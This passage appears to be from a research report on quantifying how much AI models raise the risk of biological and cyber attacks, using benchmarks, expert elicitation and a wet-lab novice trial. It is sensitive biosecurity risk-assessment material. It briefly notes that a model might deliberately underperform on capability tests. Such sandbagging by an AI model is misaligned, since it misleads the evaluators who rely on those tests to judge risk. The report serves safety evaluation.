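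Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting around safeguards. This figure does not measure the probability that an attacker defeats safeguards, because it comes from an automated reading of participants' written comments and counts everyone who did not mention a problem. The same analysis recorded a refusal by a language model for 22% of the control group, who were not supposed to be using one, so it cannot be very precise.

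### Why a ratio of test scores is not a ratio of probabilities

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 5.4 times as high as the control group. Part of that ratio comes from how the test is marked. A modeller who multiplied a novice's chance of completing a production stage by 5.4 would therefore be including the effect of a marking choice that corresponds to nothing in a real attack. Suppose a question has five statements and a participant judges each one independently. Someone who judges 55% of statements correctly gets all five right 5% of the time, and someone who judges 77% correctly gets all five right 27% of the time. Relative uplift is 5.4 if only perfect answers count and 1.4 if each statement counts separately.

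The ratio also depends on how many difficult problems a project contains and whether the actor has to solve all of them. The test questions are hard to answer by searching the web, so the control group was bound to do badly, but a real project would also include many problems the actor could solve by searching. Suppose a project involves eight ordinary problems, each of which a novice solves 80% of the time with or without AI, and two that are as hard as the test questions. If the novice has to solve all ten, the ordinary problems cancel out of the ratio and relative uplift is 5.4 squared, or about 29. If the outcome depends instead on the average share of problems solved, the same test scores imply a rise from 65.0% to 69.5%, a relative uplift of 1.07.

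Writing a protocol is closer to the real task than answering a set of questions, but the score is also hard to convert into a probability. In Anthropic's virology protocol trial, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as others who had only the internet, but the protocols written with the model still averaged 5.6 critical failures. The ratio doesn't give the chance that a protocol would work or that its author could carry it out.

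Anthropic wrote that it runs trials with people because measuring AI's contribution to biological risk takes more than a model's quiz score. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) also points to a gap between computer-based results and practical usefulness.

### Expert elicitation in six steps

Test scores can still be evidence about a stage probability if someone with relevant experience interprets them. Expert elicitation, which is common in the nuclear industry, is a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. For AI, the modeller describes what a model can do and asks the experts how likely an actor with access to the model would be to complete the stage.

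The December 2025 methodology by Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which supplied the general chain formula, turns this procedure into a six-step method. First, the modeller chooses scenarios by listing types of actor, target and attack, combining them, and keeping a small set that is plausible and represents the wider risk. In their work on cyber attacks, the lists gave 560 possible combinations, far too many to model. Second, the modeller breaks each scenario down into the parameters of the chain formula.

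The third step is to estimate every parameter without AI, from historical rates, case studies and expert review. To test the review, Murray and colleagues gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified and supported with false reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test had only one reviewer, in a field with many past attacks to compare against. A reviewer of a biological model would have far fewer cases to draw on.

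In the fourth step, the modeller picks an indicator for each parameter, usually a benchmark. Its tasks should resemble those of the stage, other researchers should accept it as a sound measure, and the best current models should score well below the maximum. Murray and colleagues also prefer a few substantial tasks that they can rank by difficulty, because the next step depends on that ranking.

In the fifth step, the elicitation, the experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate how likely the actor is to complete the stage with the model's help if that task is the hardest the model can solve. A model can solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their reasons,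 take questions from superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy), and revise their estimates. They do not have to agree, because the modeller combines their final answers mathematically.

This method takes a lot of work. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyber attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For one ransomware model with ten parameters, each expert had to make fifty sets of estimates. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. One expert gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave identical answers for every level of difficulty.

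For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model simulate five experts. On the ransomware model, which also had human estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70% lower. Agreement between people and a language model is weak evidence of accuracy, since both may be wrong.

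The sixth step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws its values from distributions fitted to the experts' estimates. In each run, all the values come from the same expert, which preserves the disagreement between experts. If one expert gives each of three stages a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.3, the products are 0.216 and 0.027, an eightfold difference, and their average is 0.12. Averaging the experts at each stage before multiplying would instead give a single value of 0.45³, or 0.09.

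Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation probably understates extreme outcomes, because the experts' ranges express uncertainty about average values. They also note that if testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, its scores will be too low on every benchmark, and so will the estimates based on them at every stage.

### A pilot on one stage of a cyber attack

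Earlier in 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried out the elicitation step in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked experts about a single stage of a cyber attack, so their numbers do not apply to biology. In the scenario, a criminal group has already used deceptive email to get into a large company's systems and now has to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

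The indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. They told the experts to assume that the attackers had access to the model's full capabilities, so the chance that attackers could bypass its safeguards would need a separate estimate.

Of the twenty experts invited, seven answered all the questions. The researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the question. The workshop lasted two hours and allowed 15 minutes per puzzle: seven and a half to read the material and make a first estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. Murray and colleagues concluded from the results that the models of the time would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise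 it to 40–65%.

The second range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard puzzles would help them greatly. Group B argued that a puzzle is an isolated problem while a real operation involves many connected ones, and that few people know how to use a model well in one. For the hardest puzzle, Group A's final estimates were 70%, 70% and 75%, and both of Group B's were 38%.

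Discussion brought the estimates of some members within each group closer together, but it could not bring the two groups closer to each other because they met separately. Five estimates formed this way are not independent, and for some purposes they are closer to two opinions than to five. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimates with each new puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

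### From a score to a probability

The published estimates are detailed enough to build a simple curve. The table gives the average final estimates of the five experts with complete answers, three from Group A and two from Group B. Relative uplift is the average of all five divided by the 25% baseline.

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B | All five | Relative uplift |
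|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.0% | 25.5% | 27.0% | 1.08 |
| 42 minutes | 41.7% | 27.5% | 36.0% | 1.44 |
| 123 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 35.4% | 1.42 |
| 244 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 48.2% | 1.93 |
| 330 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 58.2% | 2.33 |

Suppose a new model reliably solves puzzles that took the fastest humans up to three hours, and fails on harder ones. Three hours is 47% of the way from 123 to 244 minutes, so a straight line between those two points gives a success probability of 41.4%, a relative uplift of 1.66. If nothing else in the chain changes, the expected number of attacks rises by 66%. The increase is 92% with Group A's estimates alone and 26% with Group B's alone. Murray and colleagues fitted a smoother curve using Bayesian methods, which give less weight to points where the experts disagree more.

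The average dips slightly at the third puzzle. A more capable model should never help an attacker less, so a modeller would normally keep the curve from falling. One expert considered the third puzzle more tedious than creative, even though it takes longer to solve, so solving time is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

### When the test saturates

A test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Suppose three models are released in turn. The first solves puzzles up to the 244-minute one, the second also solves the 330-minute one, and the third solves the whole test easily. A modeller reading from the curve would enter 48% for the first and 58% for the other two. The third model might be far more useful to an attacker than the second, but the risk model would show no increase.

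After saturation, the top of the curve gives only a lower limit on the true probability, which could be anywhere from 58% to 100%. With a baseline of 25%, relative uplift could therefore be anywhere from 2.3 to 4. For a chain of three such stages, the combined factor would be between 13 and 64. A Monte Carlo simulation that fixed each stage at 58% would always give the lowest value, 13.

Extending the curve is unreliable. A straight line through its last two points reaches 100% at a solving time of about eleven and a half hours, which would make success certain for any attacker with an AI system at that level. The modeller can instead ask experts about an AI system that solves every task, as Murray and colleagues did for all nine of their risk models. Estimated risk was significantly higher with such a system than with those available in 2025, although they advise against using their exact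 numbers for decisions. But this adds only one point to the curve, and it cannot distinguish between two systems that both solve every task.

The remaining option is to find a harder test and repeat the elicitation, which can take experts up to a month of part-time work. On Cybench, the best models of late 2024 could reliably solve puzzles that took people up to about half an hour. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the whole set. So an elicited curve can lose much of its useful range within a few years.

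Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far enough below the maximum that the test could still distinguish it from better models. But its score was already well above the experts' average, which makes elicitation harder. A virologist can compare a model that scores 20% with colleagues who know about as much, but has no such colleagues to compare with a model that scores 80%. Zhang and colleagues observe that even human experts are losing the ability to evaluate models' performance reliably.

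The elicited curve may also level off before the test saturates. If hands-on skill limits an actor more than knowledge does, raising the score from 50% to 90% may barely change the stage probability. Group B's estimates in the pilot followed a similar pattern, rising by only 13 percentage points from the baseline to the hardest puzzle. When skill is the main limit, a harder knowledge test would add little, and the modeller would need evidence about skill instead.

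### Applying the method to biology

By December 2025, Murray and colleagues had tested their method in depth only on cyber attacks. The closest biological work they cite is Righetti's, which starts from hypothetical study results.

The main biological tests do not fit the method well. Murray and colleagues avoid benchmarks made up of many small tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, because an expert would have to combine many answers to judge a single parameter. The Virology Capabilities Test is one of these benchmarks. A score of 48% also doesn't show which questions a model can answer, so an expert cannot assume it has mastered everything up to a certain difficulty. Murray and colleagues describe these rules as simplifications that later work could relax. Longer tasks, such as writing a protocol, would suit the method better, but they need graders, which removes much of the cost advantage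 of a benchmark.

Finding experts would also be harder, since fewer people know both biology and AI than know both cybersecurity and AI. Biology has the advantage that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the baseline. If thirty years passed without an attack of a given kind, and the rate was constant, a rate above 0.1 a year would be hard to defend, because there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing none. This limit helps detect a baseline that is much too high, but not errors in the experts' judgment of AI's effect.

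Uplift trials could provide that check. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions for cyber uplift studies before the results are known, and biologists could do the same. Before a laboratory trial, experts would look at the model's test scores and estimate what share of each group would complete the task. If their estimates were far off, a modeller would have reason to distrust the same experts' figures for stages that no trial has measured.

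## Laboratory trials with novices

In a wet-lab trial, participants do physical laboratory work, and researchers record how many complete it. The resulting success rate is much closer to a stage probability than a plan score or test score is. It is relevant to the production stage of an attack chain, in which an actor has to make the biological material. These trials are slow and expensive, and most published ones have had ten participants or fewer.

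### The Active Site trial

The large exception is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They ran it in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had a four-hour introduction to language models, then 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

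The AI group could use any current model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. At the start, these included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended.

The five tasks represent parts of the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce on its own. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but were told only the goal of each task. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

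The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them. Four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding these participants did not change any of the conclusions.

### Results by task

Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). If the models made no difference, the group with models would do at least this well about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The table gives the results for each task. A milestone is an intermediate goal that Hong and colleagues set in advance.

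| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI | Relative uplift (95% confidence interval) | Milestone with AI | Milestone without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid handling | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | – | – |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 75% | 64% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 29% | 24% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 13% | 13% |
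| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 18% | 9% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | – | – |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This result is suggestive at best, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and comparing only the people who stayed loses some of random assignment's protection against bias. But 64 people from each group met the attendance requirement, so there is no sign that one group lost more people than the other.

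Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the direction of the main result. The success rates would have been 7.8% in the AI group and 6.6% in the comparison group, a relative uplift of 1.18 instead of 0.79. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, makes the same point and puts more weight on the individual tasks, where there were more successes to compare.

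A modeller who multiplied the success rates for the three core tasks would greatly underestimate how often participants in both groups completed all three. The products are 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without, which would be a relative uplift of about 1.6. One reason for the underestimate is that only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. Another is that the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Nine members of the control group produced the virus, and five of those nine also completed the other core tasks, although only 18% of the control group as a whole succeeded at cloning.

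The chain formula avoids this problem in principle, because each stage's probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages. But the rates in the table are averages over all participants, including those who had already failed other tasks. So for a model with a single production stage, the combined result for the three core tasks is a better starting point than the product of the separate rates, even though it is based on only nine successes.

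### Measures of progress

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after liquid handling into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one, which captures partial progress that counting only completed tasks would miss. For 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. The exception was the last step of cloning. Active Site's summary gives the figure as 16 of 17, apparently because the steps were counted differently.

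The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. A group with a few more people starting a task will therefore tend to be ahead at every later step. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

AI also seems to have saved time. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, counting people who never succeeded as taking the whole trial. Successful participants with AI needed a median of three attempts, compared with four in the control group. For liquid handling, the medians were five and eight. Hong and colleagues found no significant time savings on the three later tasks.

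The virus production results depend heavily on where researchers set the threshold for success. More of the AI group achieved full success (18%) than reached the supposedly easier milestone (13%), because the two used different measurements. After the trial, but before they knew which group had done better, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success to a fifth of its original value, because the amount of material they had supplied limited what participants could produce. This was reasonable, but the 12% and 18% success rates therefore depend partly on the trial's supplies, and modellers should not treat them as the chance of producing a useful quantity of anything.

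### The pooled estimate

Because there were so few successes on the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model treats the tasks as related, so the result for one task influences the estimates for the others, and it allows some participants to be more skilled overall. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (a range that holds the true value with 95% probability, given the model and the data) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

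This is probably the most useful single number from the trial, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after the planned comparisons turned out to have too few successes, and the figure applies to only one task. For all three core tasks together, the same model estimates an uplift of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), lower than the 2.9 that cubing the single-task figure would give. The estimate is lower because the cloning result was poor and because people skilled enough to complete every task were more likely to succeed without help anyway.

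### Smaller trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, participants had to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Relative uplift fell from 3 to 1.3 because the control group had more failures to recover from. Both results are weak statistical evidence of uplift. Even if AI made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would fall in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Experts also advised participants who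 got stuck, so the success rates, particularly after two attempts, are higher than novices would have achieved without that advice.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should observe in detail how AI helps or hinders people, rather than aim for statistical significance. In their own preparatory work, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text version used in the pilot did not have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

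They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, since an easy task leaves no room for uplift. Following this advice too closely makes the results imprecise. In the Active Site trial, cloning and virus production left plenty of room for uplift, but so few people succeeded that the confidence intervals are very wide. Cell culture gave the clearest result because about half the control group (55%) succeeded, but that baseline also limited relative uplift to at most 1.8. A trial needs both very hard and moderately hard tasks, or far more participants.

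The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported more striking results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of its own testing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI also found in internal studies that novices with AI can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks.

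Neither finding contradicts the Active Site trial. The fivefold figure is for writing protocols, so it belongs with the planning studies even though AISI's testing involved a laboratory. The other finding, that novices can succeed with AI, is evidence of uplift only when compared with how often similar novices succeed without it. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI also succeeded at hard tasks, but about as many succeeded without it. Hong and colleagues count AISI's work among earlier laboratory studies that had ten participants or fewer, were short, or both.

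No published wet-lab trial appears to have used models released in 2026 or measured uplift among trained biologists, partly because such trials are slow and expensive. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that AI companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. The co-author proposes a trial about every six months, and cheaper tests for models released in between. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed.

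### What the trial leaves out of the production stage

A modeller estimating a probability for the production stage has to adjust for the differences between the trial and a real attempt. Most of these differences make the trial's success rates too high, but their effect on relative uplift is often harder to judge.

| Feature of the Active Site trial | Success rates, compared with a real attempt | Relative uplift, compared with a real attempt |
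|---|---|---|
| Harmless, relatively simple virus | Too high | Unclear |
| 156 hours of laboratory time | Too low | Unclear |
| Equipment and materials supplied | Too high | Possibly too low |
| Paid volunteers | Unclear | No difference found between types of participant |
| No need for secrecy | Too high | Probably little affected |
| Separate tasks | Too high | Unclear |

Active Site notes that the virus in the trial is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. A harder task would lower success rates in both groups, which would leave more room for a large relative uplift. But AI does not necessarily help more on harder tasks, as the cloning result shows.

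The time limit works in the opposite direction, and its effect could be large. If the control group's 6.6% success rate applied independently to each eight-week period, someone who kept trying for six periods, or about a year, would have a 34% chance of success. The true figure could be lower, because people who fail once are probably less able than average, or higher, because they learn from their failures. More time could also lower or raise relative uplift. People without AI might catch up, as they did on the second attempt at Los Alamos. Hong and colleagues consider it possible that the AI group would instead turn its lead on the intermediate steps into completed tasks.

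Participants were given a working laboratory, so they did not have to find and set up equipment, which would be difficult for a novice. If AI is good at advising on that work, the trial did not measure some of AI's contribution. Participants also did not have to use what they had made in one task for the next, so an error in cloning could not ruin their virus production. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the participants could have run a laboratory or completed a whole project by themselves.

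Paid volunteers differ from attackers in ways that could make their success rates either lower or higher than attackers' would be. A committed attacker might persist where a student loses interest, and the trial counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Excluding them raises the success rates for the core tasks only slightly, to 6.3% with AI and 7.8% without. On the other hand, participants averaged about 115 on a test of nonverbal reasoning with a population mean of 100, which puts the typical participant ahead of roughly 84% of people. Higher scorers were more likely to succeed at cell culture, so a less selected group of novices would probably have done worse. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of AI depended on reasoning ability or experience in biology, but they could test this only for cell culture, and the trial was large enough to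 detect only large differences.

An attacker would have to hide the work from suppliers, neighbours and colleagues, which takes time and rules out many sources of help. Participants in the trial did not have to hide their work, but they could not ask other people for advice. They could read online forums but not post on them, and Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging. Because these restrictions applied to both groups, relative uplift in the trial already reflects a situation in which an AI system is the only available adviser.

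### Why gains on tests did not carry over

In Zhang and colleagues' study, models from the same period as those in the Active Site trial made novices more than three times as accurate on computer-based tests. For a typical laboratory task, the estimated effect is a factor of 1.4. Several explanations for this difference fit the evidence, and they have different implications for future models.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices do not know what to ask and cannot recognise a bad answer. Experts write test questions with the correct technical terms and the relevant details, so Zhang's novices could pass the questions to a model. A novice at a laboratory bench first has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it. This would explain why the same models could help novices a lot on a test but only a little in an experiment.

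The models also made mistakes. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This was clearest in cloning, where models frequently gave participants incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group but was no quicker to submit correct ones. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

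Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show a model what is wrong with an experiment. The METR article argues that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, so it may underestimate what people will achieve with more practice or better tools. However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. If poor use were the main problem, heavier users would probably have done better, unless they used the models more because they were struggling.

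Repeated attempts probably also explain some of the gap. A test allows one answer per question, but participants in the laboratory could see that they had failed and try again. As in the attack chain, repeated tries shrink relative uplift. If AI triples the chance of solving a problem on a single try, from 10% to 30%, it raises the chance of solving it within eight independent tries by a factor of only 1.65.

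Models' test scores have continued to rise since the trial. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, about as well as teams of leading virologists. Models that make fewer mistakes should narrow the part of the gap that wrong answers caused. They would help less when novices cannot describe a problem, and they would not change the effect of repeated attempts.

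### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many biologists explain the gap differently, and think the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching somebody experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. She argues that published protocols have existed for decades and that the hard part is carrying them out. Even moving liquid with a pipette depends on feel, and students sometimes need more than fifty attempts to get it right. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a model that supplies better information will not help much.

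In a 2025 paper for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They point to people without formal training who have succeeded at complex technical projects. They also argue that much of the knowledge experts call tacit can be written down, and that a language model can then explain it.

The Active Site trial supports each side in part. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group also became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

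The task-by-task results do not fit the idea that hands-on skill was the main barrier. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half the control group taught themselves to do it from the internet. Hong and colleagues describe this as much higher than they had anticipated, although their own sample-size calculation had assumed 53%. Nearly four in five people in the control group also passed the liquid-handling task, after a median of eight attempts, though the task used a simple dye and not the fragile molecules Olvera has in mind. Far fewer people succeeded at cloning, where many of the difficulties Hong and colleagues describe were in choosing the right sequences and materials, which is information a better model could get right.

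Cell culture was also where AI made the clearest difference, so models may be able to teach some practical skill, or at least help people learn it with fewer failures. The trial does not show how far this extends, because the procedures were relatively simple and each participant spent only 156 hours on them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the September 2026 review, still treats limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts.

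Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if an attack needs seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance of completing them all is below 1%, and it remains very low even if AI helps with some of them. This is correct about absolute risk, but relative uplift could still be substantial. If AI raised the chance of success at two of the seven steps to 90%, the overall chance would slightly more than triple, from 0.8% to 2.5%.

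The dispute affects how a modeller should project the trial's results forward. If wrong information was the main obstacle, an uplift of 1.4 describes the models of mid-2025 and will soon be too low, if it isn't already. If practical skill was the obstacle, the figure may hold for several generations of models. In that case uplift could be larger for trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and can recognise a bad answer. Testing this would mean recruiting experts instead of students and, for work on new designs, finding a way to measure success where no established protocol exists. According to the METR article, both would probably be substantially harder than Active Site's trial.

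## Entering null and small effects in a risk model

The main result of the Active Site trial was null, meaning that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A modeller still has to enter a number, or a range of numbers, for the production stage of a risk model. Depending on how the modeller chooses it, the same trial can make AI appear to lower the risk of an attack by a fifth, leave it unchanged or raise it by a third.

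### Three ways to enter the same result

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. A modeller could set relative uplift to 1, as if the trial had shown that AI makes no difference, or use the observed ratio of 0.79 (5.2% divided by 6.6%). The modeller could also treat uplift as uncertain and run the whole range of plausible values through the risk model, usually in a Monte Carlo simulation.

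The table applies these options to stage C of the five-stage example chain, which produces 0.004 attacks a year without AI. It includes the 95% confidence interval from the core tasks alone and the 95% credible interval from the Bayesian model in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which uses the results of all five laboratory tasks.

| Entry for stage C | Relative uplift | Expected attacks per year | Average interval |
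|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | 1 | 0.0040 | 250 years |
| Observed ratio | 0.79 | 0.0032 | 317 years |
| Range from the core tasks alone | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.0010 to 0.0105 | 1,042 to 95 years |
| Range from the Bayesian model | 0.69 to 2.35 (average 1.32) | 0.0028 to 0.0094 (average 0.0053) | 362 to 106 years (189 at the average) |

Entering 0.79 in the risk model implies that giving attackers chatbots would prevent about one attack in five. AI can hinder people, and the AI models' wrong advice about cloning may have done so. But one more success in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, so the counts are weak evidence of a protective effect.

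Setting uplift to 1 avoids this odd conclusion but ignores the size of the trial. A modeller who did this for every null result would enter 1 for both the Los Alamos pilot, which had five people in each group, and a trial with thousands of participants, although only the large trial would justify it.

A modeller can carry the range from the core tasks through the chain by fitting a bell curve to the logarithm of the ratio, centred on a ratio of 0.79 and as wide as the confidence interval implies. AI then raises the risk in about 35% of the simulation's draws and at least doubles it in about 6%. The average draw is 0.95, above the central 0.79, because a few large values pull it up. The expected number of attacks depends on the average, so it is only 5% below the baseline. The Bayesian model instead gives a 78% probability that AI helps people complete the core tasks.

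Replacing every draw below 1 with 1 raises average uplift in the core-task simulation from 0.95 to about 1.2. Some modellers may justify this by arguing that attackers can ignore bad advice, but the same rule would produce apparent uplift from a trial of a useless model, because it keeps the chance results that favour AI and removes those that do not. A modeller who believes that AI cannot make attackers worse off should build that belief into the statistical model before fitting it to the data.

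Small, uncertain effects also compound. If three stages each had the Bayesian model's average uplift of 1.32, and their uncertainties were independent, total risk would be multiplied by 2.3 on average, with a 95% range of about 0.7 to 6. If one unknown, such as how well attackers use AI, determined uplift at all three stages, the range would widen to between 0.3 and 13. Entering 1 at each stage would leave out both the average increase and the uncertainty.

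### How strongly the counts favour no uplift

A likelihood calculation compares how well different sizes of uplift explain the result. If each participant with AI has a probability p of completing the core tasks, the chance that exactly four of 77 succeed is

C(77, 4) × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁷³

where C(77, 4) is the number of ways to choose four people from 77. The table first fixes the control group's true rate at the observed 6.6% and calculates this chance for four sizes of uplift. The last column drops the assumption that the control rate is known. For each size of uplift, it uses whichever control rate best explains the results of both groups.

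| Assumed effect of AI | Success rate with AI | Chance of exactly 4 successes in 77 | How many times likelier the result is under no uplift | The same, with the control rate uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | 6.6% | 17.6% | 1 | 1 |
| 1.4-fold rise | 9.2% | 8.3% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Doubling | 13.2% | 1.3% | 13 | 2.6 |
| Rise of 10 percentage points | 16.6% | 0.18% | 97 | 38 |

The trial is therefore strong evidence against a rise of 10 percentage points but almost no evidence against a 1.4-fold rise. Its evidence against a doubling depends heavily on the true control rate. The control group's five successes in 76 are compatible with a rate from about 3% to 14%. If the rate were 4%, a doubling would bring the AI group to 8%, or about six expected successes, so observing four would not be surprising.

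A modeller can use these ratios to work out how far to revise an earlier opinion. Someone who thought before the trial that a 1.4-fold rise was three times as likely as no uplift should still think it more likely afterwards, by about 1.4 to 1 if the control rate is known. Someone who gave each row of the table a probability of 25% would have started with a 50% chance that AI at least doubles success. The trial would lower that chance to about 6% if the control rate is known, and to about 19% if it is not.

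### Statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a trial finds a significant difference when an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. To have 80% power with the usual 5% threshold for significance, a trial needs about 50 people in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 25%, but about 435 to detect a rise from 5% to 10%.

Hong and colleagues planned for a large effect, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They calculated that about 75 people in each group would give them 90% power to detect that difference. At those rates, about 14 people would have succeeded without AI and 31 with it, but only five succeeded without AI and four with it.

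Given the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had an estimated power of about 36% to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a rate of about 12%) and 73% to detect a tripling (about 17%). If AI had doubled the odds, a trial like this one would have produced a null result nearly two-thirds of the time.

Low power also distorts significant results. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant difference, a relative uplift of about 2.6. A modeller who enters significant results as measured and all others as 1 (no uplift) would therefore have entered either 1 or at least 2.6 for this trial, both of which are wrong if the true uplift is 1.5.

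The Bayesian estimate for a typical task is a relative uplift of 1.4. Detecting a rise of that size in the core tasks, from 6.6% to 9.2%, would take about 1,640 people in each group, more than twenty times as many as took part. Detecting the same relative uplift from a baseline of 50% would take about 93 in each group.

### Composite outcomes and task-level models

A composite outcome combines several results into one, which in the Active Site trial meant completing all three core tasks. This outcome resembles a production stage more closely than any single task does, because an attacker who failed at one of them would have no virus. But the precision of a ratio depends mainly on the number of successes, and very few participants complete every task. Estimating the composite ratio as precisely as the ratio for cell culture would have taken more than twenty times as many participants.

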